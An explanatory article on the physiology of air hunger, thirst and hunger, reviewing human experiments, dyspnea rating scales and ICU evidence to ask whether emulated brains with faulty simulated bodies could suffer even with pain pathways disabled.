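# Air hunger, thirst and hunger as possible distress in simulated bodies

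## What are air hunger, thirst and hunger, and why would a simulated body matter to them?

Air hunger is the uncomfortable urge to breathe that a person feels during a long breath hold. It is faint or absent at first and grows until the break point, when the person cannot stand it any longer and takes a breath. The cause is mostly chemical. The body keeps producing carbon dioxide, which builds up in the arterial blood. Chemoreceptors (cells that respond to dissolved gases and acidity) then increase the respiratory drive, which is the strength of the brainstem's signal to breathe. The lungs also stay still, so the rhythmic signals that normally come from their stretching are missing. *Enhanced Deep-Inspiration Breath Hold Superior to High-Frequency Percussive Ventilation*, a study of breath holding for lung-cancer treatment, adds two other influences: falling oxygen, which matters mainly when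 someone has hyperventilated beforehand, and anxiety, which may make the break point come sooner.

The person is uninjured at this point, but the sensation signals an unmet need and creates an urge to do one particular thing. Thirst and hunger are states of the same kind. Thirst signals a shortage of water or an excess of salt and creates an urge to drink, while hunger signals a shortage of food and creates an urge to eat. Banzett, Lansing and Binks (2021), in *Air Hunger*, call the urge to breathe a primal sensation and class it with thirst, food hunger and pain as a warning about the state of the body.

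Air hunger is one form of dyspnea, the medical term for breathing discomfort of any kind. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* divides dyspnea into at least three sensations with partly separate causes. The sense of breathing effort goes with hard-working breathing muscles, and chest tightness goes with narrowed airways. Air hunger goes with too little ventilation for the body's needs, which makes it the most similar of the three to thirst and hunger.

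### Unmet needs and injuries

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps quantities such as blood carbon dioxide, saltiness and energy stores within a narrow range. Much of it happens without being felt. When water runs short, for instance, hormones make the kidneys retain more of it. But the kidneys can only slow the loss. Replacing the water takes behaviour, since the animal has to find some and drink it.

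Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal condition. According to *Immunoception*, the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the adjective "interoceptive" in 1906 to separate these senses from the ones that face outwards. The sensors include cells that respond to chemicals, saltiness, glucose and stretch. *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health* (Ueno, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) widens the term to include the regulation of bodily signals. The narrower meaning is more useful for a simulated body, which must first give the brain something to sense.

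Nociception is the detection of injury or threatened injury by specialised nerve cells, and it normally leads to pain. *Dyspnea affective response* presents a standard definition of pain alongside the American Thoracic Society's definition of dyspnea. The definition of pain ties it to "actual or potential tissue damage". The definition of dyspnea describes breathing discomfort that varies in quality and intensity, and does not mention damage.

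A homeostatic sensor responds to changes, even small ones, in a quantity that is always present, whereas a nociceptor fires when force, heat or the chemistry of damaged tissue threatens harm. Physiologists usually track carbon dioxide by measuring end-tidal PCO2, the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of an outbreath. It is a good estimate of the level in arterial blood and is around 40 mmHg at rest. In one experiment that Banzett and colleagues describe, experimenters gave healthy volunteers extra oxygen throughout while progressively cutting the amount of air they could breathe. The volunteers reached the limit of what they could tolerate when their end-tidal PCO2 was only 6 mmHg above its resting level.

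The paths into the brain also differ. Signals of injury below the neck travel up the spinal cord, but air hunger does not need the cord. Banzett and colleagues include data from people with complete spinal lesions at the very top of the neck, who presumably feel nothing from the chest wall. These people felt moderate air hunger when experimenters raised their carbon dioxide and held the ventilator steady, and larger breaths relieved it. Part of the chemical signal travels from the carotid bodies, small sensors beside the main arteries of the neck, along a nerve that runs straight to the brainstem. *Physiology of nitrogen* reviews evidence that breath holds last far longer after surgeons have removed these bodies.

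Air hunger can fade as soon as the right act happens, even if the act doesn't help the body, whereas a burn keeps hurting after the hand has left the stove, and no single act settles it. In a 1994 experiment, a volunteer held a breath to the break point, took five breaths of a mixture with 8.2% oxygen and 7.5% carbon dioxide, and then managed a second hold. The five breaths made the blood gases worse but substantially eased the air hunger, because they stretched the lungs. An input that reduces a homeostatic distress, as this stretching did, is a relief signal.

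### Denton's primordial emotions

The Australian physiologist Derek Denton called these states primordial emotions, meaning feelings that signal a bodily need and compel action to meet it. In *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness*, Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008) divide a primordial emotion into a specific sensation, which becomes urgent when the need is severe, and a compelling intention to satisfy the need. The intention is also specific, so severe thirst makes an animal want to drink without increasing its desire to eat or mate. Even the amount is specific, since animals tend to take in roughly what they have lost. A primordial emotion can be mild, but at full strength it can fill consciousness and take over behaviour.

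Denton's list is long. Besides thirst and the hungers for air, food and particular minerals, it has sexual arousal, the urges to urinate and defecate, the desire for sleep after severe deprivation, the avoidance of changes in core temperature, and pain. Denton and colleagues contrast all of these with emotions such as anger, fear and affection, which the eyes, ears and nose usually set off, and they concede that any such classification is to some extent arbitrary. (They also argue that primordial emotions were the first form of consciousness to evolve, a separate and more speculative claim.)

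Including pain somewhat blurs the line between needs and injuries. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig, whose work Denton and colleagues draw on, also treats pain as a homeostatic emotion like itch, hunger and thirst, because it reflects an adverse condition in the body that demands a response. One can accept this and still keep the distinction, because pain has its own sensors, and silencing them does not deal with the other feelings in the group.

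Denton and colleagues emphasize how quickly these feelings end. Thirst can vanish after a few minutes' drinking, and air hunger after two or three deep breaths. They give the example of a grazing animal that has lost 2–5% of its body weight in water. It can drink that back in two to five minutes and leave the water hole before a predator arrives. Signals from its mouth, throat and gut have ended its thirst by then, although its blood will stay too concentrated for at least another ten to fifteen minutes while the gut absorbs the water.

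They also allow that homeostasis can work without any feeling. They suggest that fish in salt water may drink by reflex, with no conscious intention. So a circuit that detects and corrects a deficit does not prove distress, in a fish or in a computer.

### From sensor to feeling

Physiologists know the route from sensor to feeling in outline, and it is similar for air hunger, thirst and hunger. Many signals from the chemical sensors and stretch receptors go first to the brainstem, where some nuclei control breathing and others receive signals from the internal organs. One of these, the parabrachial nucleus, is in Craig's account the main place where homeostatic signals come together. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, handles much of the regulation of water and energy. It contains the AgRP neurons, which are active when the body lacks energy and drive eating. Signals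 pass from these lower regions through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to the insula and the cingulate cortex. The insula is a region of folded cortex beneath the side of the brain that receives signals about the state of the body, and the cingulate cortex is on the inner face of each hemisphere. Craig links the direct activation of these two areas to a sensation and a motivation that appear together, which is very close to Denton's two parts.

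Banzett and colleagues favour the view that air hunger depends on a corollary discharge to the cortex, a copy of the command to breathe that the brainstem sends to the breathing muscles. The carbon dioxide reading itself probably does not reach the cortex. On this view, air hunger arises when the command is strong and the lungs do not inflate to match. *Equine Welfare during Exercise*, a review of breathlessness in horses, gives the same explanation. Nobody yet knows at what level of the brain the lung-stretch signal relieves air hunger.

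The sensors for thirst are inside the brain, in the front wall of the third ventricle, one of its fluid-filled cavities. Denton and colleagues show brain scans of a man made thirsty by an infusion of strong salt solution. Activity rose both in that front wall and in the cingulate cortex. After he drank, activity fell in the cingulate cortex but stayed high in the region of the sensors. Sensor activity can therefore continue without the feeling of thirst, so it is not enough to establish whether a brain is thirsty.

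The insula was active in all 16 imaging studies of breathing discomfort that Banzett and colleagues compiled, and it is also active in pain, thirst and food hunger. "Disabling the pain pathways" is therefore ambiguous. Silencing the nociceptors ought to leave air hunger unchanged, but changing the insula might affect several of these feelings at once.

### Emulated brains and the bodies they need

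A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular nervous system closely enough to reproduce how it works, usually from a scan of its wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces their internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or lack it. Nobody has a faithful emulation of a human or a mouse, and the most complete models so far are of small animals such as the fruit fly.

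Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in symbols. A system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next according to

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

where I is the input and f is the system's internal dynamics. A simulation has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. An emulation has to have the same f. The definition leaves I open, and that gap is where the trouble with bodies comes in. If the copy of f is perfect and the input is the one a suffocating body would supply, the emulation ought to go through the same changes of state as a suffocating brain.

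The body model is the simulated body that supplies an emulated brain with inputs and carries out its outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that early emulations have an "adequate" body, one that gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act. They say a "convincing" body, which would feel nearly the same as the original, can come later. They expect that fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones will be enough. This standard is reasonable for engineering but weak for welfare, because an animal can function and act while very thirsty.

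Some of the inputs do not arrive along nerves. The thirst sensors respond to the saltiness of the blood and of the fluid in the brain's cavities, and chemoreceptors in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the body is also a chemical environment for the brain, and that people notice most of that chemistry only when it acts on a region such as the hypothalamus and makes them hungry or thirsty. A wiring diagram shows where a salt-sensitive cell lies and which other cells it contacts, but not the concentration at which it starts to fire or how salty the living animal's blood was. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that current wiring maps carry little information about receptors and ion channels, and that someone must supply hormones and other body-wide signals when an emulation gets a body.

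Supplying the right number is harder than supplying an arbitrary one, as Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo in an interview about virtual bodies. Most hormones that affect appetite and mood change over seconds to minutes and in fairly simple ways, so simulating them takes little computation, but Sandberg said "the headache is figuring out what affects their production".

Sandberg has also made the best-known proposal for sparing emulations from suffering. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) suggests judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes the practical advice to assume that emulated animals may be as sentient as the originals, and to consider "virtual painkillers or leaving out pain systems from the simulations". That would deal with the pain of a pinched tail, but not obviously with the effects of a body model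 that holds carbon dioxide too high, never stretches a lung, or leaves the salt reading at an arbitrary value. Could an emulated brain with its pain pathways disabled still be in distress because its simulated body is wrong?

No one has observed distress from air hunger, thirst or hunger in an emulation. The measurements all come from living people and animals. Applying them to an emulation means assuming that the copied circuits respond to a false reading as the living ones respond to a true one, and that a computer running those circuits can feel anything.

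## How unpleasant is air hunger compared with pain and other discomforts?

A sensation can be strong without being very unpleasant. A runner at the end of a race breathes about as hard as she ever will but may not mind it much, whereas a patient who feels only a little short of air can be miserable. A single rating of breathlessness combines intensity and unpleasantness, but unpleasantness matters most when comparing air hunger with pain.

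Pain researchers were the first to separate the intensity of a sensation from its immediate unpleasantness and from the emotions, such as fear, that may follow once the person takes in what is happening. The Multidimensional Dyspnea Profile, a questionnaire, applies this scheme to breathing. *Beyond Breathlessness Intensity* describes the current version, which has 11 ratings from 0 to 10. One rates unpleasantness, from "neutral" to "unbearable". Five rate particular sensations, including air hunger, effort and chest tightness, from "none" to "as intense as I can imagine". The other five cover anxiety, frustration, depression, anger and fright. Earlier versions also had a rating for overall intensity. The form takes a few minutes, so people fill it in afterwards and rate a specified period, usually the last half-minute or so of the discomfort.

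### Air hunger against hard breathing

Banzett, Pedersen and colleagues (2008), in *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea*, first tested this questionnaire to find out whether some kinds of breathing discomfort are more unpleasant than others that are equally intense. Twelve healthy people did three tasks. In the work task, they breathed as hard as they could against a resistance, doing 15 times the work of resting breathing, while their carbon dioxide stayed normal. In the other two tasks, the experimenters caused moderate or severe air hunger by raising the volunteers' carbon dioxide and giving them less air than they would have breathed freely. They set the moderate level so that people would rate their dyspnea about the same as in the work task, and increased the severe level until the air hunger was intolerable.

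| Task | End-tidal PCO2 above rest | Unpleasantness divided by intensity (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal breathing work | none | 0.64 |
| Moderate air hunger | 6.1 mmHg | 0.95 |
| Intolerable air hunger | 7.7 mmHg | 1.09 |

The two scales have different end points, so a ratio means little by itself. A value of 1.09, for example, does not show that the feeling was more unpleasant than intense. But the ratios can be compared between rows. For the same reported intensity, moderate air hunger was about one and a half times as unpleasant as maximal work. The work task always ended because the volunteers could not reach a higher breathing target, and none of them signalled severe discomfort.

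The experimenters then asked the volunteers which task they would prefer to repeat, and all 12 chose the work. This is the best evidence in the experiment because it does not depend on how each person uses a rating scale. If the volunteers had chosen at random among the three tasks, the chance of all 12 choosing the work would be about one in 530,000. Still, the group was small and the tests were brief.

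*Stimulus‐dependent sex differences in dyspnoea* (Dunsford, Radivojevic and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 34 healthy adults aged 19 to 35. In the work trial, participants had to lift a weighted plunger with each inbreath, and the weight kept increasing. Two people stopped because of discomfort, and the rest because they could no longer lift the weight. In the air hunger trial, the experimenters raised carbon dioxide in steps while participants kept their breathing close to its resting level. Two people could not tolerate this long enough to give usable data. Of the other 32 people, 22 stopped because the discomfort was intolerable and ten because they could not keep their breaths small enough.

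However, the trials did not fully separate the two sensations. People rated both effort and air hunger highly in both trials. At the end of the work trial, mean unpleasantness was 7.6 out of 10 for men and 6.3 for women, so breathing work at its limit is also quite unpleasant, even if people would rather repeat that trial.

### The succinylcholine patients

All these volunteers could stop when they liked, but the people in a 1963 Canadian study, *Some Effects of Succinylcholine Chloride in Conscious Human Subjects*, could not. Succinylcholine paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the person awake. Vandewater, Laverty and others gave the drug to 14 men with chronic alcoholism, after trying it on themselves and their colleagues. They intended it as aversion therapy, in which patients learn to associate alcohol with something dreadful.

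Each man lay on a couch with a drip already running. At a signal he did not know about, someone injected 20 mg of the drug into the drip. In the seven patients with complete records, breathing faltered 24 to 45 seconds after the injection and stopped no more than 25 seconds later. The first breaths returned 65 to 180 seconds after the faltering began, so the men went without breathing for roughly one to three minutes. Two of them needed a hand-operated respirator. Several made feeble movements, as if trying to pull a mask off their mouths, before they lay completely still.

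About twenty minutes after the men's breathing had recovered, the researchers asked them to describe the experience. All the men emphasised that being unable to breathe was extremely frightening, and said that difficulty moving made it worse. They also described blurred vision, a dry mouth, muscle sensations (including pain), and "fear of impending dissolution" (that is, of dying).

The procedure was unethical. The researchers intended to terrify the men. They told them that it was a possible treatment and would be highly stressful, but they concealed the moment of injection, and the men could not ask to stop once they were paralysed. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve it now.

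As evidence about air hunger it is also weaker than it first appears. Sudden paralysis is frightening in its own right. It came without warning, the twitching muscles hurt, and a man who finds that he can neither breathe nor call for help has every reason to think he is dying. Nobody took ratings, and no patient was paralysed with a ventilator supplying enough air, which is the comparison one would want. The study establishes that the whole experience was terrifying, but not how much of the terror came from air hunger. (Later researchers paralysed informed volunteers while controlling their carbon dioxide, which removes some of these confounds.)

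### Air hunger from too little oxygen

Lack of oxygen can also cause air hunger, through the carotid bodies. According to *Physiology of nitrogen*, it feels much like the air hunger caused by raised carbon dioxide but takes a larger change to trigger. Marked discomfort appears when carbon dioxide in the lungs rises by about 10 mmHg or oxygen there falls by 40 to 50 mmHg.

In that review, the three physiologists use the point to argue against nitrogen as a method of execution or assisted suicide. Advocates of the method expect a peaceful death because someone breathing pure nitrogen can still get rid of carbon dioxide. The physiologists reply that once oxygen in the arterial blood drops below about 60 mmHg, the carotid bodies drive breathing very hard. The harder breathing then washes out the remaining oxygen faster, which stimulates the carotid bodies further.

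It is less clear how long a person breathing nitrogen would feel air hunger. In one experiment the physiologists cite, people who hyperventilated while breathing nitrogen lost consciousness within 17 to 20 seconds. Witnesses to Alabama's nitrogen executions in 2024 described several minutes of gasping, choking and retching. Both accounts can be true, because a mask on a struggling prisoner may work less well than laboratory equipment, and people can gasp while unconscious. The physiologists, who openly oppose the death penalty, base their case on how breathing is controlled and on eyewitness accounts, not on unpleasantness ratings from people who had breathed nitrogen. They give good grounds for thinking that low oxygen causes air hunger, but they can only infer how bad it becomes before a person loses consciousness.

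### Breathlessness in hospital

Hospital staff usually record dyspnea as a whole, so their figures may include discomfort other than air hunger. In people on ventilators, air hunger seems to be the larger part of dyspnea. *Air Hunger Far Exceeds Dyspnea Sense of Effort during Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) followed 27 patients through an hour of unassisted breathing after more than three weeks on a ventilator. By the end, 83.3% chose "Not getting enough air" to describe their discomfort, alone or together with "Too much effort", and 16.7% chose effort alone. Their dyspnea scores correlated with carbon dioxide and airway resistance but not with the work of breathing, although their breathing muscles were working almost three times as hard as normal.

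Breathlessness (dyspnea) is common in hospital patients. In ICU Management & Practice (2024), Alexandre Demoule and Maxens Decavèle summarise about 50 studies of ventilated patients. The median prevalence of dyspnea was about 45%, and those who had it typically rated it between 40 and 60 out of 100. *Breathlessness assessment, management and impact in the intensive care unit*, a review covering 2,822 patients, reports a weighted mean prevalence of 49% for those on invasive ventilation, with a range of 34% to 66%. Outside intensive care, Decavèle, Serresse and colleagues report in *‘Involve me and I learn’* (2022) that dyspnea affects more than 15% of patients at hospital admission and half of those in the emergency room.

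Staff tend to miss air hunger in ventilated patients. Fewer than half of these patients can report their symptoms reliably, and observers underestimate symptoms even in those who can. Demoule and Decavèle cite a study in which patients rated their dyspnea at 50 out of 100, while nurses and physicians rated it at 20.

The most recent large study, *Dyspnea is related to clinical outcomes in patients weaning* (Janssen, Endeman and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 156 patients in 13 Dutch hospitals who were coming off a ventilator with a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the front of the neck. Researchers asked them about dyspnea every day. Of the 151 who could communicate on at least one day, 58% reported it at some point, with a median severity of 6 out of 10. Patients were often being treated with opioids, which they had on the day of 57% of the assessments.

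Dyspnea is also associated with later trauma. Demoule and Decavèle report that 29% of ventilated patients with dyspnea had post-traumatic stress disorder 90 days after admission, against 13% of those without. In the Dutch study, each additional day with dyspnea during periods off the ventilator was associated with about 2.4 more points on a questionnaire on which 22 points indicates probable post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither result proves that dyspnea caused the trauma, because the sickest patients may be both the most breathless and the most traumatised. Also, only 54 of the 109 Dutch survivors who received the questionnaires returned them. Still, the Dutch link held after Janssen and colleagues adjusted for the number of days on which a patient could communicate, and it would be expected if repeated suffocation causes lasting psychological harm.

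### Is it worse than pain?

Demoule and Decavèle call dyspnea "among the worst suffering that a human being can experience". They argue that it can be far worse than pain because it so consistently brings a fear of dying. Many patients say the same. *‘It helps my anxiety because I’m managing my breathlessness’* reports interviews with people receiving palliative care for advanced lung disease. One compared breathlessness to climbing a mountain "with a plastic bag over your head" and another to "drowning in air". But Demoule and Decavèle's argument is mainly about the emotions that follow the sensation, and some pains, such as that of a heart attack, bring the same fear.

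Decavèle and colleagues asked 55 trainee emergency doctors about their past pain and breathlessness, and the trainees rated the pain higher. Forty-seven recalled a painful event, most often a broken bone, and gave it a median rating of 8 out of 10. Seventeen recalled frightening breathlessness, mostly from asthma, and gave it a median of 6. The ratings depend on which injuries and attacks the trainees happened to have had, so the difference may reflect fractures and mild asthma more than pain and suffocation in general.

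Fifty-three of the same trainees then made themselves breathless by breathing through a narrow tube, into a closed bag or against a stiff valve, for a median of one minute. They rated the intensity at 6 again, but the unpleasantness at 8. So the recalled 6 may understate how bad the earlier attacks felt, if the trainees were remembering how intense the attacks were. Most of them used the tube, which adds effort as well as air hunger. Decavèle and colleagues found no difference between the three methods, although the 2008 experiment would lead us to expect one.

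Some of the hospital evidence also counts against the strongest claims. Average ratings of 4 to 6 out of 10 are well below the top of the scale. Demoule and Decavèle also cite a study of ventilated patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) in which the worst memory of intensive care was poor sleep. Suffocation came next, in 55% of patients.

None of these studies gave the same people measured amounts of pain and air hunger and then asked which they would rather repeat. Without that, the comparison depends on setting a number from one scale beside a number from another, and this is shakier than it looks. Suppose that u is how bad a feeling is and M is the worst feeling of that kind the person can imagine. A rating is then roughly

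r = 10 × u/M.

A rating of 6 for pain and a rating of 6 for air hunger mean equal suffering only if the top of the scale represents the same amount of suffering for both. Most people have had serious pain but have never come near suffocating, so they are largely guessing how bad the worst air hunger would be.

People's idea of the worst sensation they could imagine can change during an experiment. Eight participants in Dunsford and colleagues' study rated a stage 10, defined as the worst they had ever experienced or could imagine, then completed stronger stages and rated those 10 as well. Doctors usually treat 4 out of 10 as the point where dyspnea becomes clinically important, but Demoule and Decavèle cite a study in which 30% of patients with ratings below 4 found their discomfort unacceptable.

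It is reasonable to put severe air hunger in the same range of unpleasantness as severe pain, but none of these measurements support ranking it above pain in general.

### Differences between people, and the effect of control

People vary widely around these averages. In the experiment reported in *Dyspnea affective response*, researchers raised carbon dioxide until people were about 90% of the way to "stop now". Healthy volunteers reached that point after an average rise of 10.5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so a rise of 6 or 15 mmHg would not have been unusual. Patients with COPD found air hunger of a given intensity about as unpleasant as healthy people did. The groups were small, but the researchers found no sign that years of illness had made patients more or less sensitive to it. Dunsford and colleagues expected women to find air hunger worse than men did, but found no difference.

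A person's most recent experience may matter more. In the same study, participants who began with the work trial rated the unpleasantness of a fairly heavy breathing load at 4.3, while those who had already done the air hunger trial rated an equivalent load at 7.1. This is surprising, because one might expect hard breathing work to feel like a relief after air hunger.

Knowing they can stop probably makes people less afraid. At the higher level of discomfort in *Dyspnea affective response*, healthy volunteers rated their fear at only 19 out of 100 and patients at 30, although anxiety was higher, at 41 and 54. People were close to the limit of what they would tolerate but not very afraid, so the unpleasantness of air hunger cannot simply be fear. The trainee doctors also had full control and still rated the unpleasantness at 8.

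Knowing when breathlessness will end seems to help too, though the evidence is mixed. *The effect of unpredictability on the perception of breathlessness* (Pavy, Torta and von Leupoldt, 2024) reviewed nine experiments with 435 healthy adults. In one, people breathed against a heavy resistance for 20 seconds while a screen showed either a countdown or random numbers. Without the countdown they were more afraid and found the breathing more unpleasant, but not more intense. In most of the experiments, people were more afraid when breathlessness was unpredictable, but only two of the five that measured unpleasantness found an increase. Nearly all the experiments used resistances or brief blockages rather than raised carbon dioxide, so the results may not apply to air hunger.

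If it does apply, the laboratory figures probably understate how unpleasant air hunger is for anyone who cannot stop the stimulus and does not know how long it will last. If an emulated brain could feel air hunger at all, a faulty body model would put it in that position unless its operators had given it a way to signal and told it roughly when the run would end.

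## What produces air hunger, and what relieves it?

Air hunger begins with two sets of chemoreceptors. The carotid bodies respond to carbon dioxide, acidity and low oxygen. The central chemoreceptors, cells near the surface of the brainstem, respond to carbon dioxide indirectly. The gas passes easily from the blood into the brain, where it combines with water to form an acid, and the cells fire faster as the fluid around them becomes more acidic. Both sets send signals to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, where networks of neurons generate the rhythm of breathing and set the respiratory drive.

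When carbon dioxide rises, the medulla sends a stronger command to the breathing muscles, which move more air and usually clear the excess carbon dioxide before the person notices anything. Air hunger appears when breathing cannot increase enough to match the command.

In the pathway *Air Hunger* describes, the corollary discharge, a copy of the command to breathe, travels from the medulla through the midbrain and thalamus towards the cortex, and signals from stretch receptors in the lungs counteract it. The urge to breathe is then roughly the part of the command that lung movement has not cancelled.

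Low oxygen adds only slightly to air hunger. Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1996), in *Stimulus-response characteristics of CO2-induced air hunger in normal subjects*, put 16 people on a ventilator and lowered their end-tidal oxygen to between 60 and 75 Torr. This reduced both the carbon dioxide level at which air hunger began and the level at which it became intolerable by only 2 Torr. If experimenters lower oxygen suddenly while a ventilator keeps breathing constant, air hunger rises and then partly subsides. When the same people breathe freely, their breathing follows the same pattern, which suggests that the same drive produces both.

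During a breath hold, the command to breathe probably continues but is prevented from producing breaths. Physiology News describes a 1963 study in which Emilio Agostoni had three people swallow a catheter that recorded pressure in the gullet and electrical activity from muscle. The physiologist Mark Noble recalls in *Heroic experiments in man by Abraham Guz* that the diaphragm became active more often and more strongly as the hold went on. These involuntary contractions are an indirect sign of the command, but nobody can yet record from the breathing neurons of a human brainstem.

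### How much carbon dioxide it takes

The standard way to measure air hunger is to hold a person's breathing constant and raise carbon dioxide in small steps. Chapman, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma*, used this method to compare three people with brain tumours with ten healthy controls from an earlier study. Participants breathed in time with a metronome from a bag that received only as much air as they used at rest, so they could not get more by breathing deeper or faster. Each minute the experimenters added more carbon dioxide to the bag, which raised end-tidal PCO2 by 2 to 3 mmHg. Every 15 seconds a light prompted participants to mark a 10 cm line from "none" to "extreme", the limit of what they could tolerate.

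The healthy controls began to feel air hunger at an average of 43.2 mmHg. Above that threshold, their ratings rose by an average of 11% of the line for each mmHg. Let P be end-tidal PCO2 in mmHg and A the rating as a percentage of the line. Then, in round numbers,

A = 0 when P is 43 or less,

A = 11 × (P − 43) when P is between 43 and 52,

A = 100 when P is 52 or more.

At 47 mmHg, for example, the average person would mark the line a little below the middle. A rise of only about 9 mmHg takes a person from no air hunger to as much as they can stand.

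Few people are close to average on both the threshold and the slope, which had standard deviations of 5.1 mmHg and 4 percentage points. Someone with a threshold of 38 and a slope of 15 would reach the limit of tolerance at about 45 mmHg. Someone with a threshold of 48 and a slope of 7 would feel no air hunger at that level and would not reach the limit until about 62. The average also depends on who takes part. When Chapman and colleagues kept only the three controls who best matched their patients in sex, height and weight, the slope was 15.5.

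The 1996 experiment gave similar figures for a larger group. The experimenters held each carbon dioxide level for five minutes. Air hunger began on average at 43 Torr, 4 Torr above the resting level, and was intolerable by 50, a slope of about 14% per Torr. The figures agree a little more closely than expected, since these volunteers were getting twice their resting ventilation, and the extra lung movement should have raised their threshold.

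The formula applies only while breathing is restricted. When Banzett and colleagues let the same 16 people breathe freely, the threshold rose by 5 Torr and the slope fell by half. By those figures, a carbon dioxide level of 50 Torr is intolerable on the ventilator but produces a rating of only about 14% in someone breathing freely. Both changes make sense if the urge to breathe is roughly the drive minus the relief from lung movement. People who can breathe freely take in more air as carbon dioxide rises, so the relief grows along with the drive.

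The formula also describes people who have learned to use the scale. *Dyspnea affective response* used separate practice days to make ratings more consistent, and excluded two healthy volunteers and three patients whose ratings still did not follow the stimulus closely enough. The top of the scale marks each participant's own limit. The formula also does not account for time, which matters when carbon dioxide changes quickly or stays high for days.

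### Air hunger in paralysed people

Many physiologists once thought that air hunger came from the breathing muscles. On this view, when someone holds their breath, these muscles contract harder and harder without moving any air, and their signals produce the discomfort.

Early evidence suggested that air hunger came from the diaphragm. In the 1960s the physiologist E. J. M. Campbell paralysed himself with curare, a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles. He could then tolerate a pause in the ventilator for much longer than he could normally hold his breath. Noble was the next subject and had the same result. Abraham Guz's group blocked the phrenic nerves, which carry the breathing command to the diaphragm, and this seemed to confirm the idea. A patient whose diaphragm was paralysed by polio also lacked the sensation, as did a patient with a spinal injury at the third neck vertebra,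 who breathed using only his neck muscles.

A breath hold is a poor measure of air hunger. Its length depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the blood at the start, how full the lungs are and how determined the person is. A better test is to keep a paralysed person's breathing constant, change their carbon dioxide level and ask them to rate their air hunger.

Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, studied four healthy, unsedated people. The researchers paralysed them completely with vecuronium while a ventilator delivered oxygen-rich gas in breaths of fixed size and rate. They changed the carbon dioxide in the gas without telling the volunteers, who rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. At a median end-tidal PCO2 of 35 Torr the volunteers felt little or no air hunger, and at 44 Torr all four reported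 severe air hunger. Before the paralysis they had given the same ratings at essentially the same PCO2 levels. Afterwards they chose the terms "air hunger", "urge to breathe" and "shortness of breath", compared the sensation to breath holding, and said that paralysis had not fundamentally changed it.

Because this result contradicted an old belief, an independent laboratory repeated the experiment. Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, paralysed three fully conscious people with atracurium. To confirm the paralysis was complete, they stimulated the nerves to the diaphragm and a foot muscle as strongly as was useful, and neither muscle responded. An inflated cuff on one arm preserved finger movement for the first 20 to 30 minutes, so the subjects could give ratings on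 a 10-point scale.

Gandevia and colleagues raised carbon dioxide in three ways. Subjects reported "severe" discomfort at an average of 46 mmHg when they rebreathed their own air, 42 when the experimenters stopped the ventilator to imitate a breath hold, and 52 when they rebreathed their own air with extra carbon dioxide added. None of these figures differed significantly from those in the same people just before paralysis. The methods themselves probably explain the order. During the imitation breath hold, the lungs were still, so stretch gave no relief. With added carbon dioxide, the level rose quickly, and the feeling may have lagged behind it.

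Paralysis did not lengthen the breath holds, which also contradicted Campbell's result. It did not change the carbon dioxide level at the break point either.

The two experiments involved only seven people, and at least one subject in each was an author of the study and so knew what was at stake. Even so, they show that people can have severe air hunger when no breathing muscle is contracting. The 1990 study concealed changes in carbon dioxide from its subjects, which makes it unlikely that they were just reporting what they expected to feel. These results are hard to reconcile with Noble's conclusion, which he maintains in his later recollections, that the sensation during a breath hold needs a contracting diaphragm.

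Muscles do affect the sense of effort. Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) used a drug to partly paralyse people who were breathing more than 30 litres a minute, either because high carbon dioxide was driving their breathing or because they were breathing just as hard on purpose, with their carbon dioxide near normal. The drug reduced the largest breath they could take by 39%, so they needed a stronger command to move the same amount of air. Ratings of work and effort rose in both conditions, but air hunger rose only when carbon dioxide was driving the breathing. It stayed at zero when people breathed hard on purpose. A strong command to breathe therefore feels like effort, and can also feel like suffocation if it comes from the brainstem rather than the cortex.

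### Relief from moving the lungs

In Flume and colleagues' 1994 experiment, five breaths of stale gas made a second breath hold possible. The volunteer rated discomfort on a scale whose maximum was the feeling at the break point. When the volunteer started breathing again, discomfort fell quickly but not instantly, even as the blood gases got worse.

The relief could have come from the movement of the lungs, the movement of the chest wall or the contraction of the muscles. *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger*, a 1996 study, gives evidence against muscle contraction as the source. Six healthy adults had their carbon dioxide raised to 46 mmHg. They took 17% more air when they breathed for themselves than when they controlled a ventilator to relieve their air hunger. The ventilator did much of the muscles' work, so if contraction were a source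 of relief, they should have needed more air from the ventilator than when they breathed for themselves.

Experiments on people with nerve damage help to distinguish the role of the lungs in relieving air hunger from that of the chest wall. Patients with high spinal lesions got relief from larger breaths, although they presumably had no feeling from the chest wall. Their vagus nerves still carried signals from the lungs to the brainstem. In one experiment on five such patients, the relief was clear in four, and small breaths produced almost the same sensation as extra carbon dioxide had earlier.

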